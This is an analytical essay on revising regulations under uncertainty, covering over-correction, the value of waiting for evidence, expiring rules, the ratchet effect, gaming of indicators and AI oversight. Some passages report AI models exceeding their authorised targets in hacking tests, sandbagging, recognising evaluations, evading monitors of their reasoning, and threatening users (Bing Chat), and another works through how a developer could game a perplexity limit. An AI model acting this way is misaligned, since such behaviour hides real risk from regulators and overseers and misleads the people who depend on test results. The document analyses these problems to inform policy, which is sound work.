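Besides misjudging a rule, an agency can make results worse by changing it in response to each new figure, as a simple experiment shows. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper. Even with the funnel directly above the target, the marbles roll a little and come to rest around it. The person then starts moving the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss, so if a marble lands three centimetres to the left, the funnel goes three centimetres to the right.

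W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers, used the funnel experiment to warn managers against adjusting a process before studying why it varied. Deming called such adjustments "tampering", according to the Deming Institute. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists four rules for the funnel from Deming's 1986 book and concludes that leaving the funnel alone is best for a stable process. One of the worst mistakes is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, which lets it wander away from the target. A regulator would do something similar if it made each year's result the next year's target.

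Suppose an agency aims for 100 minor incidents a year because it has judged that preventing more would cost too much. It controls the number by changing how many inspections it requires, and its current requirement produces an average of exactly 100. One year, by chance, there are 112 incidents. The agency requires enough extra inspections to prevent 12, which lowers the next year's average to 88. If chance then lowers that year's count by 8, the agency sees 80 incidents and removes enough inspections to raise the average to 108. Each correction moves the average away from 100 by the amount that chance had changed the previous count, and the new year's chance variation is added to that error.

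The *correction share*, k, is the fraction of the measured gap that the agency tries to close at once. In a stable process, correcting this way multiplies the variance of the results by 2/(2 − k). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The formula follows from two steps:

- After each revision, the error in the setting is (1 − k) times the old error, minus k times the latest noise.
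- Once the process has settled down, the variance of the setting error no longer changes from one revision to the next, which makes it k/(2 − k) times the variance of the noise. Adding the noise in the results themselves gives 2/(2 − k).

Closing the whole gap each time (k = 1) therefore doubles the variance and increases the typical miss by about 40 per cent, from 10 incidents to 14 in the example. Closing a fifth of the gap adds only 11 per cent to the variance. At k = 2, the agency overshoots by as much as it was originally wrong, so the process never settles.

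Few agencies would choose k = 2, but they could easily reach it by accident. If a new requirement has twice the expected effect, an agency that tries to close the whole gap will correct twice as much as it should. This is a good reason to aim for less than full correction.

Late data make matters worse. Suppose a rule is too lax by 10 units, and each yearly review uses figures from the year before last year's change. At the first review, the agency closes the gap. At the second, its figures still show the old gap, so it tightens the rule by another 10 units, making it 10 too strict. At the third, the figures come from the year when the rule was right, so the agency leaves it alone. The next two reviews use figures that show the rule is too strict, and the agency loosens it by 10 units each time, which makes it too lax again. This cycle repeats every six years even if the data contain no noise.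 With noise, the swings get larger over time.

| Share of the gap closed each time (k) | Variance of results, data on time | Variance of results, data one period late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 2 | Grows without limit |

The variances in the table are relative to the variance with no corrections, which is set to 1. The delay has little effect when an agency makes small corrections, but the agency loses control of the process if it insists on closing the whole gap.

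The funnel is much simpler than a rule. The model has one number to adjust, a known response, and a target that is equally bad to miss in either direction. Real agencies also read case files, and may learn from them whether a bad year had a particular cause. Deming's advice applies to ordinary variation, but an agency that finds a specific fault should fix it.

The advice to leave the funnel alone also assumes that it is already aimed properly, but a new rule may well be off target from the start. If the right setting stays constant, the agency does best to close the whole of the first measured gap, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on, which amounts to using the average of all its measurements so far. This supports fairly large revisions early on and smaller ones later.

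### When the right rule keeps moving

The calculation changes if the right setting changes over time. A limit that suits this year's products may be too loose for next year's, and if the agency never corrects it, the limit will become more and more outdated. The agency then has to balance the risk of reacting to random variation against the risk of missing a real change.

Let r be the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the noise. If the drift is random from year to year, the best correction share is:

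k = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2

Engineers use this standard result to track a moving object from imprecise measurements. The table compares the best correction with two fixed ones, again setting the variance of the noise alone to 1.

| Drift in a typical year, compared with noise | r | Best k | Variance at the best k | Variance if k = 0.1 | Variance if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
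| About a third as large | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Equally large | 1 | 0.62 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

When drift is slow, the cautious agency does well, and the eager one nearly doubles the variance without any benefit. But when drift is as large as the noise, the eager agency comes close to the best possible result and the cautious one does far worse, so too much caution can do more harm than too much eagerness. If the data arrive a year late, the best share in the last row falls from 0.62 to about 0.39, which weakens the case for moving quickly but doesn't remove it.

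More frequent reviews help less than one might expect. If an agency reviews its rule every quarter instead of every year, each review has a quarter of the data, so its estimate of the yearly rate has four times the noise variance. The right setting has also had only a quarter of the time to drift. Together these divide r by 16. The best correction falls from 0.62 at a yearly review to about 0.22 at a quarterly one. Four quarterly corrections close about 63 per cent of the original gap, so the agency moves at almost the same overall speed in smaller steps. If it kept closing 62 per cent of the gap at every quarterly review, it would mostly be responding to noise.

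### Fast drift and thin data in AI

AI capabilities have moved fast. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI added the hardest tier to FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems it uses to test AI models. Professors and postdoctoral researchers had mostly drawn the new problems from their own research. The best model at the time scored about 5 per cent, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

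Even this indicator is noisy. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch AI ran an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, twice, it solved six of the 48 problems each time, but not the same six. The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 problems in the hardest tier and removed 7, so the scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. But a rise of more than 90 percentage points is far too large for the noise or the revision to explain.

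The value of r depends on how fast the right rule changes, so rapid improvement in AI models does not by itself show that r is high or that regulators should revise their AI rules quickly. If models get better at mathematics, that may not change how a hospital should report a missed stroke, but it may matter a great deal for a computing threshold meant to identify the most capable models. Nobody has measured how fast the right rule changes in either case.

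The noise in harm data is also large. With 20 injuries a year, the variance of the yearly count is about 20. If changes in technology would typically add or remove 2 injuries a year under an unchanged rule, r is 0.2 and the best correction share is about 0.36. If they would typically add or remove 10, r is 5 and the best share is about 0.85. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the agency would have to separate drift from chance in the same small counts, which could take many years. For most AI harms, regulators don't even have reliable counts. The European Commission's first yearly review had to rely mainly on incidents reported in the news.

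An agency can get faster answers from laboratory tests. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible and recorded how often they went beyond the target they were authorised to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. About two dozen attempts by each model would be enough to show a difference that large, and a laboratory can run those in a day.

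Such tests are a good basis for deciding which systems need attention. But a regulator cannot use them to estimate how much harm a rule prevents without evidence that models which overstep in the laboratory also injure people outside it, and getting that evidence requires the missing harm data. A company testing its own product has an interest in the result. A model can also improve on one test while getting worse on another. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

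It makes sense for a regulator to quickly update the parts of an AI rule that depend on things it can measure well, such as computing power or the time a report takes to arrive. For requirements meant to prevent rare injuries, the drift formula doesn't justify fast updates in general, because nobody knows the number to put into it.

### The shortest useful cycle

An agency can estimate the minimum time between revisions by adding up the time firms need to change what they do (the *compliance lag*) and the time needed for observation, analysis and rulemaking. The table uses the figures for the invented reporting agency to show how much this minimum depends on what the agency wants to find out.

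| Stage | With one year of data | To confirm a fall in repeats from 30 to 20 per cent | To confirm a fall from 20 to 15 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance lag | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Observation | 12 months | 35 months | 132 months |
| Analysis | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Rulemaking | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | Under 3 years | Nearly 5 years | Nearly 13 years |

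The table counts only the time after the rule takes effect, so the agency must have enough data from before then. Four months for analysis is also optimistic. Allsop notes that the main national evaluation of British speed cameras appeared in December 2005, about 20 months after its crash data ended in March 2004.

By this measure, the three to five years between reviews in most of the EU's digital laws is reasonable for common events but far too short for rare ones. The interval also has to start when firms begin to comply, which the AI Act's fixed review dates do not ensure. In the EU and Colorado, legislators changed their AI laws before the main duties applied, so they had no results from those duties to learn from.

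An agency can shorten some stages more safely than others. A software company may be able to comply with a new notice requirement within weeks, and agency staff can write the analysis plan and draft possible amendments while the data come in. But the agency can shorten the observation stage only by finding more incidents, choosing a more frequent indicator or accepting less certainty. If it amends the rule again before the results of the last amendment arrive, it will be relying on data from before that amendment. It can still hold reviews more often than it changes the main requirement, to catch smaller problems such as a confusing form.

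## When is it right to change a rule before the evidence is in?

A regulator should change a rule before the evidence is in if waiting would probably do more harm than a mistaken change. That depends largely on which effects the regulator could undo later. Acting early makes sense when the regulator could easily repeal the new rule but nobody could reverse the harm it is meant to prevent. If firms could never recover the cost of complying, and the harm would stop as soon as the rule took effect, it makes sense to wait.

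*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report notes that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years and evidence about AI's effects on society is slow to arrive. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

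The dilemma is worse for some risks than others. Researchers have solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, but rely on laboratory studies, models and theory to assess dangers that might come with future capabilities. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake governments should prefer to risk.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Few people object to basing policy on evidence, but there is disagreement about how much a government needs before it acts. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

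Bommasani and a slightly larger group made a fuller case in 2025, urging governments to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older technology. Suppose a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous microbe. If a search engine finds the same instructions in ten minutes, the chatbot adds little risk, and tighter control over sales of laboratory materials might protect people better than a rule about chatbots. The group also wants governments to speed up the production of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers, who risk bans or lawsuits when they probe a model's weaknesses.

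*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had already criticised the 2024 version. It argues that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The news site Transformer similarly observes that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe.

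Casper and colleagues also warn that industries facing regulation have often tried to delay it by demanding more evidence, as tobacco companies did. They complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The 2025 version lists its authors' company roles and acknowledges that the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies.

They agree on much of the remedy too. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information. They propose 15 process rules,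 including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. Several of the 15 closely resemble measures that Bommasani and colleagues favour, and both Bommasani and Casper helped to write the 2026 safety report.

Casper and colleagues want these duties to be compulsory partly because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could later come up in court. That seems right, but they understate the burden of some process rules. Registering a model means filling in a form, while an independent risk assessment could take specialists months. A process rule can also become a way to delay action if a legislature asks for reports every year and never says what it would do about them. The remaining dispute is about substantive rules, where it helps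 to work out the value of waiting for evidence.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting can itself be valuable. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build there next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is built over. Preserving it therefore leaves time to learn what it is worth. Economists call the expected gain from this delay *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, this gain exists only if the decision is uncertain and irreversible and waiting will bring new information.

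The same reasoning applies to rules, but it can favour either changing a rule now or waiting for evidence. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a new AI product is dangerous. A dangerous product does €240 million of harm in each of two periods unless a strict rule prevents the harm. At the end of the first period, the agency learns whether the product is dangerous and can change the rule.

Suppose first that the rule requires €100 million of special equipment, which is worthless for anything else, and that harm stops as soon as the rule applies. Adopting the rule now costs €100 million. Never adopting it leads to expected harm of €120 million, from a 25 per cent chance of €480 million in harm. An agency that compared only these two options would adopt the rule now. But if it waits one period to learn whether the rule is needed, it expects €60 million of harm in the meantime and a 25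 per cent chance of then needing the equipment, which adds €25 million. The total is €85 million, which is €15 million less than adopting the rule now. That saving would disappear if the agency learned nothing while it waited.

Now suppose that the rule costs €50 million per period, and that this cost ends on repeal. Once the harm begins, it continues through both periods whatever the agency does. Starting with the strict rule costs €50 million, plus a 25 per cent chance of another €50 million, or €62.5 million in all. Waiting costs €120 million, because by the time the agency learns of the danger it can no longer prevent the harm. The agency should therefore start with the strict rule, before it knows whether the danger is real, even though the chance of danger, the yearly harm and the full cost of the rule are the same as before.

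The table also includes the mixed cases. "Strict first" and "loose first" give the expected total cost, in millions of euros, if the agency starts with that rule and corrects it after one period.

| Cost of the rule | Harm | Strict first | Loose first | Strict first is better if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can't recover it | Stops when the rule begins | 100 | 85 | 29% |
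| Firms can't recover it | Continues once begun | 100 | 120 | 21% |
| Ends on repeal | Stops when the rule begins | 62.5 | 72.5 | 21% |
| Ends on repeal | Continues once begun | 62.5 | 120 | 12% |

In general, a provisional strict rule beats a provisional loose one when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that the product is dangerous. L is the extra loss from starting with the loose rule if the product is dangerous, after subtracting any compliance costs saved. W is the extra loss from starting with the strict rule if the product is safe. If the inequality is reversed, the agency should start with the loose rule. In the last row, L is 380 and W is 50, so the two sides are 95 and 37.5.

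### Where the calculation can mislead

The formula assumes that the agency learns equally well under either rule, which is often false. If a strict rule bans a product completely, nobody finds out whether the product would have hurt anyone, and the agency may have to keep the ban for both periods at a cost of €100 million. That would still be better than starting loose in the last row of the table, but worse in the third row. An agency that starts strict should therefore usually allow some supervised use.

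It also assumes that the agency will change course. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt this for loose rules, because people come to depend on a product and then resist losing it. A harm that the agency could in principle stop may then continue, which moves the case down a row. Strict rules can also outlast their usefulness, so that a burden that was supposed to end on repeal continues.

Some events in AI clearly can't be undone. When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run it. The developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Requiring a few weeks of tests before publication would delay researchers and small companies, but a government could drop that requirement later. This case is close to the last row. Recruitment software is harder to classify. Its maker can withdraw it in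 a day, but the applicants it rejected will still have missed out on those jobs.

For possible catastrophes, the conclusion depends mostly on the estimated chance of danger. If the harm in the last row were 100 times larger, a strict start would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in a thousand. Anyone could therefore justify almost any temporary rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in a million will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula, and no record of past catastrophes can settle the disagreement. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, Rowell and Wiener (2026) recommend adaptive regulation as the default but treat extreme risks separately, urging governments to specify these risks and work through scenarios before there is any sign of them.

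Option value is also unlikely to decide most questions. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justified preserving more land, but mattered much less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. A regulator will generally gain more from better estimates of harm and cost than from a more refined theory of when to delay.

### Near misses and other early signs

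A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, triage software might overlook a stroke that a nurse notices before the patient goes home. Serious harm may be so rare that an agency needs a decade of data to find a problem, but near misses are usually more common and can reveal it sooner. American air crash investigators also study near misses.

Early signs can also come from theory. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early ozone research, in which scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, prompting people to look for it.

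People can easily take a run of good luck as evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Companies may also keep the lessons to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's assistant Bing Chat threatened some of its users. It had no means of hurting them, but the threats were a warning about what a more powerful system might do. Microsoft never published a report on the causes.

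Counts of near misses can mislead too, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. If nurses came to trust the triage software and stopped checking it, the hospital would record fewer near misses while more patients went home with untreated strokes. An agency should use near misses to decide where to investigate, but it should check that injuries have also dropped before taking fewer near misses as proof that a rule works.

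### Commitments that depend on a capability

Under an *if-then commitment*, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will restrict access and add safeguards before releasing it. Bommasani and colleagues favor these commitments because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on the response.

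Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several developers include if-then commitments in theirs. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Acting before there is proof of danger is right when the possible harm is irreversible and the safeguards can be removed later.

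The weak point of these commitments is the test, which could miss a dangerous capability and so never trigger them. Models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately performed below their ability. Developers also generally choose the threshold, run the test and decide what risk is acceptable, and others have no established way to validate that decision before release. A legislature could make the commitments binding and have someone else run the tests, but it would still need tests that models can't recognise as tests.

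Thresholds based on the computing used to train a model avoid this problem, since the model can't disguise that amount. But they don't count the computing a model uses while answering, which developers can now increase to improve its answers.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause lets a regulator act on limited evidence without making the rule permanent. An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes sunset clauses and pilots as protection against a regulator's overconfidence.

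An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule but does not give them evidence, a common weakness illustrated by the American satellite television scheme, which Congress kept renewing. The problem is worse for rare harms, because if a rule expires after three years but its effect would take eleven years to measure, legislators can only guess whether to renew it. Firms that expect a rule to lapse may also put off investing in compliance.

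It matters a good deal whether the restriction or the permission expires. San Francisco's scooter trial used an expiring permission. This suits products whose harm would be hard to reverse, because the product does not spread by default if the evidence never arrives. But it also lets an idle or overworked agency block a good product by not deciding. An expiring restriction is better when compliance is expensive and any harm would stop once the agency acted.

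### A learning plan in the rule

An agency that adopts a rule on thin evidence can at least write down what it doesn't know and how it will find out. Wegener (2026) proposes a procedure for this in *Evidence-First Regulation*. Wegener, who works at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, argues that American agencies put far more effort into forecasting a rule's effects than into measuring them. The forecasts are often wrong about basic matters. Wegener cites research on thirteen EPA rules, which found that for nearly 70 per cent of them, firms complied in ways the agency had not anticipated.

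Under this proposal, the agency sorts the questions behind a rule into three *decision states*:

- what it can reasonably estimate now;
- what it can learn only by observing the rule in operation;
- what depends on a value judgement.

For the three-day notice in the incident-reporting example, the agency could estimate the cost of weekend staff, but it would have to observe how many repeat incidents the notice prevented, because that depends on how developers and hospitals react. Data could not determine how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one injury, so the agency would have to make that choice openly.

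Four procedural tools follow from this. The agency stops refining its forecasts when further modelling would add little. It publishes a plan for what it will measure, and outsiders can comment on the plan and contribute evidence. It lists its value judgements in a table, and it sets dates for comparing its original assumptions with the results.

Separating the value judgements is probably the most original part, and it might have clarified the dispute over AI. Much of the apparent disagreement about evidence is about which mistake would be worse. If an agency stated its values for L and W, critics could dispute those directly instead of demanding another study.

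No agency has used the whole procedure. Wegener considers EPA's reviews of air quality limits the nearest precedent, but notes that they happen on a schedule rather than in response to conditions, that they obscure value judgements within the scientific record, and that EPA has legal powers most agencies lack.

The main weakness is that the scheduled reviews would not be binding. McCray and colleagues found no trace of six review cycles that American agencies had promised, and EPA completed its reviews late even under a statutory deadline. Agencies may have one selfish reason to do better. Firms can now challenge a federal rule within six years of first becoming subject to it, however old the rule is, and evidence of the rule's benefits may help the agency defend it (Federal Reserve, 2025). An agency whose rule had failed would have an incentive to avoid the review, so legislators should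 give someone outside the agency the right to demand it.

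## What does a changing rule cost, and who can bend the changes?

When a regulator changes a rule, firms may lose what they spent on meeting the old version, and if they expect more changes, they may invest too little in meeting the new one. Planned revision also gives firms and agencies reasons to distort the evidence. Firms may hide how well they could perform, and an agency may pick figures that make its own rule look good. Regulators can limit these problems, but the remedies usually cost money or slow revision.

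### Does legal certainty require a fixed rule?

Legal certainty is the requirement that people can know in advance what the law demands of them. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that EU rules must let people know precisely what their obligations are. A landlord has trouble planning if they can't tell whether a valve installed this year will meet next year's boiler rule. An official who could change the rule at will might also use that power to punish a particular landlord, so the objection to constant revision is about arbitrary power as well as the difficulty of planning.

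Schrepel replies that legal certainty doesn't require the law to stay the same. Legislators can keep the principles and core definitions stable and let officials adjust the technical details through a published procedure. Firms then know which parts may change, when the next review is due and which indicators could bring it forward. Schrepel adds that an outdated rule also creates uncertainty, because firms have to guess whether anyone will enforce it. A review can also loosen a rule, which helps small firms most, since fixed compliance costs burden them most.

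This answers the worry about arbitrary power well, because a court can check whether officials followed a published procedure. It does less about cost, because a firm that knows a rule may change in 2029 still doesn't know what the new rule will require, and firms spend much of their compliance money on meeting the details. The principle that landlords must keep boilers safe could last a century while the agency changed the approved valve every two years, and landlords would pay each time. Stable principles protect investment only if existing equipment can still be used when the details change.

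### What a short-lived rule does to investment

Suppose a company spends €10 million on equipment that is useful only for complying with one rule. Ignoring interest, the equipment costs €1 million a year if the rule lasts ten years and €5 million a year if it lasts two. The company has to decide before it knows how long the rule will last. It expects ten years of use if it sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the agency will make the equipment useless, and two years if it sees a 50 per cent chance. A reputation for frequent changes is therefore expensive even if the agency never changes this rule.

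The factory may also choose a way to comply that turns out to be more expensive. It could buy the equipment for €10 million or pay a contractor €3 million a year to treat its waste. If it expects the rule to last two years, it will choose the contractor, which would cost €6 million. If the rule then lasts ten years, the factory will have paid €30 million instead of €10 million.

Economists have found that firms invest less when policy is uncertain. In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) studied national elections around the world and found that firms invested 4.8 per cent less on average in election years. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) measured uncertainty from news coverage and found that it reduced investment most among firms whose investments are hard to reverse.

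*The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) comes closer to the question of changing rules. Many American states require electricity suppliers to get part of their power from renewable sources. These requirements led to less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a law restructuring the electricity industry than in other states. Investors apparently judged a state's promises by its record, even when that record concerned a different policy. But repealing a whole reform is much more disruptive than adjusting a number on a scheduled date, and none of these three studies measured the effect of planned revision.

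Firms also need time between learning the details of a rule and having to obey it. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules under the state's replacement AI law on 6 October 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules appear or, failing that, that there be a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and doesn't define those words. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology, banking and other business groups.

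The Chamber speaks for companies that would save money from any delay, and in the same letter it asks Colorado to weaken several duties, for example by letting companies name only the categories of their data sources instead of each data broker. Still, Crenshaw is right that informal leniency is a poor substitute for a later start date, because a new attorney general could withdraw it. But if the state waited twelve more months, people whom faulty software turned down for jobs or loans would go without the law's protection during that time, and the state would collect no evidence about the law's effects.

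### The ratchet effect

If good results lead to tighter standards, a firm has a reason not to show how well it can do. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman 1980) analysed the problem in planned economies, where managers held back because a factory that exceeded its production target could expect a higher one the next year.

The same thing can happen under a pollution rule. Suppose a power station earns €100 a year for each tonne it emits below its allowance, by selling the spare permits. It could install a filter that permanently cuts its emissions by one tonne a year. If the regulator never changes the allowance, the filter earns €100 every year, which is worth €1,100 today at 10 per cent interest. If the regulator instead lowers the allowance each year by half the remaining gap between the allowance and actual emissions,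 the filter earns €100 in the first year, €50 in the second, €25 in the third and so on, which is worth only €183 today. An owner who would have paid €400 for the filter under the fixed allowance now won't.

In general, the firm keeps this fraction of the reward:

r / (r + s)

Here r is the interest rate and s is the share of the gap that the regulator closes each year. With r at 10 per cent, the firm keeps half its reward if the regulator closes a tenth of the gap each year, and a sixth if the regulator closes half. Firms will therefore make fewer improvements if the regulator quickly turns every improvement into a requirement.

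The effect is much weaker when a firm's own results barely influence its standard. If the allowance followed the average of fifty similar power stations, the owner would lose less than 2 per cent of the reward. This works only if the firms don't agree to hold back together, and such agreements are easier to reach in an industry with few firms, such as the development of the most advanced AI models. Standards based on best practice, like those Dorf and Sabel recommend, expose the best performer to the effect most. But a leading firm may welcome a tighter standard if its rivals would struggle to meet it.

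### When the indicator becomes the target

Firms can also improve an indicator without improving what it was supposed to measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. This idea, known as *Goodhart's law*, applies widely. Suppose hospitals with short waiting lists tend to be well run. If the government then rewards short lists, a hospital can shorten its list by hiring surgeons or by making the list harder to join. Making it harder to join is cheaper, and once enough hospitals do that, a short list no longer indicates a well-run one.

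A rule with a precise limit creates a similar temptation, because firms can learn exactly how much risk it allows. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated this on a computer under five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each. Each run had 80 firms and lasted 240 periods. In every period, each firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the rule required to openly breaking it. Firms remembered which strategies had worked well and sometimes copied profitable competitors.

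The main outcome was the share of firms that stayed just inside the legal limit. The simulation tracked firms' actual behaviour separately from the regulator's measurements of it, because better measurements could make firms appear to move closer to the limit when their behaviour hadn't changed. The table gives the results for actual behaviour. Harm and rule changes are measured on the simulation's own scales.

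| Type of rule | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never revised | 36.7% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise, never revised | 41.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, revised when harm or crowding rises | 40.9% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Precise, revised by a program that learns | 38.2% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Precise, revised, with protections against gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

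Ordinary revision reduced harm a little but made no clear difference to how many firms clustered near the limit. When the regulator moved the limit, many firms shifted to stay near it. The learning program did better, but only by changing the rule far more often, which would be expensive for real firms that have to buy equipment.

The protections in the last row were a random element in the audits and a check on actual harm, which could lead the regulator to intervene even when a firm was formally within the limit. They required no additional audits. Removing the check on harm raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, whereas removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. Auditing a third more often, without either protection, left harm at 0.196.

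These numbers come from a simulation and don't describe any real industry. The simulation has no courts or lobbyists, and it assumes that precise rules help firms copy each other and make loopholes more harmful, so part of the result follows from the assumptions. When He made only the regulator's measurements more precise, 37.6 per cent of firms stayed just inside the limit, not far above the figure for the vague rule. The vague rule also had the lowest harm in the table, although the simulation leaves out much of the burden vagueness puts on firms that want to obey the law. The study does show that revising a rule more often doesn't necessarily stop firms from gaming it. Its finding about checks on harm also fits the experiment in Gujarat, where researchers exposed false audits by measuring pollution themselves.

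### When an AI model recognises the test

Tests lose their value if the product behaves differently during testing. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software for that purpose, but an AI model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its latest models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. According to passages from the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

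Suppose a model takes an improper action in 5 per cent of its real tasks, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 2.5 per cent. If the next version behaves no better in real use but recognises 90 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent. A regulator relying on those tests would mistakenly see an 80 per cent improvement and might relax a rule.

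Test results become harder to trust when models recognise tests more often, though the results may still be right, because a model can recognise a test and behave as it normally would. Good results are the most doubtful, since a model that behaves perfectly in a test it recognises may still be unsafe. Misbehaviour in such a test is still useful evidence of a problem.

### The dispute over perplexity

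In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed about an indicator before anyone had adopted it. The indicator, *perplexity*, measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower figure means better predictions. It is measured after *pretraining*, when the model has been trained to predict text but not yet to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

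Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data but described three drawbacks of limiting perplexity, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan argued that a developer could easily make its perplexity figure worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of later training that rewards successful answers and that Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk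 of unintended behaviour.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the gaming would work. Perplexity depends on the probability a model assigns to each fragment of text that actually comes next. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z therefore has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears, even though it could be extremely capable without that letter.

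Anyone would notice that trick, but a milder version might go unnoticed. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured this figure at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Suppose a developer trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to some dispensable fragment that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. That alone would worsen the figure by about 0.13, more than half the difference between those two scores.

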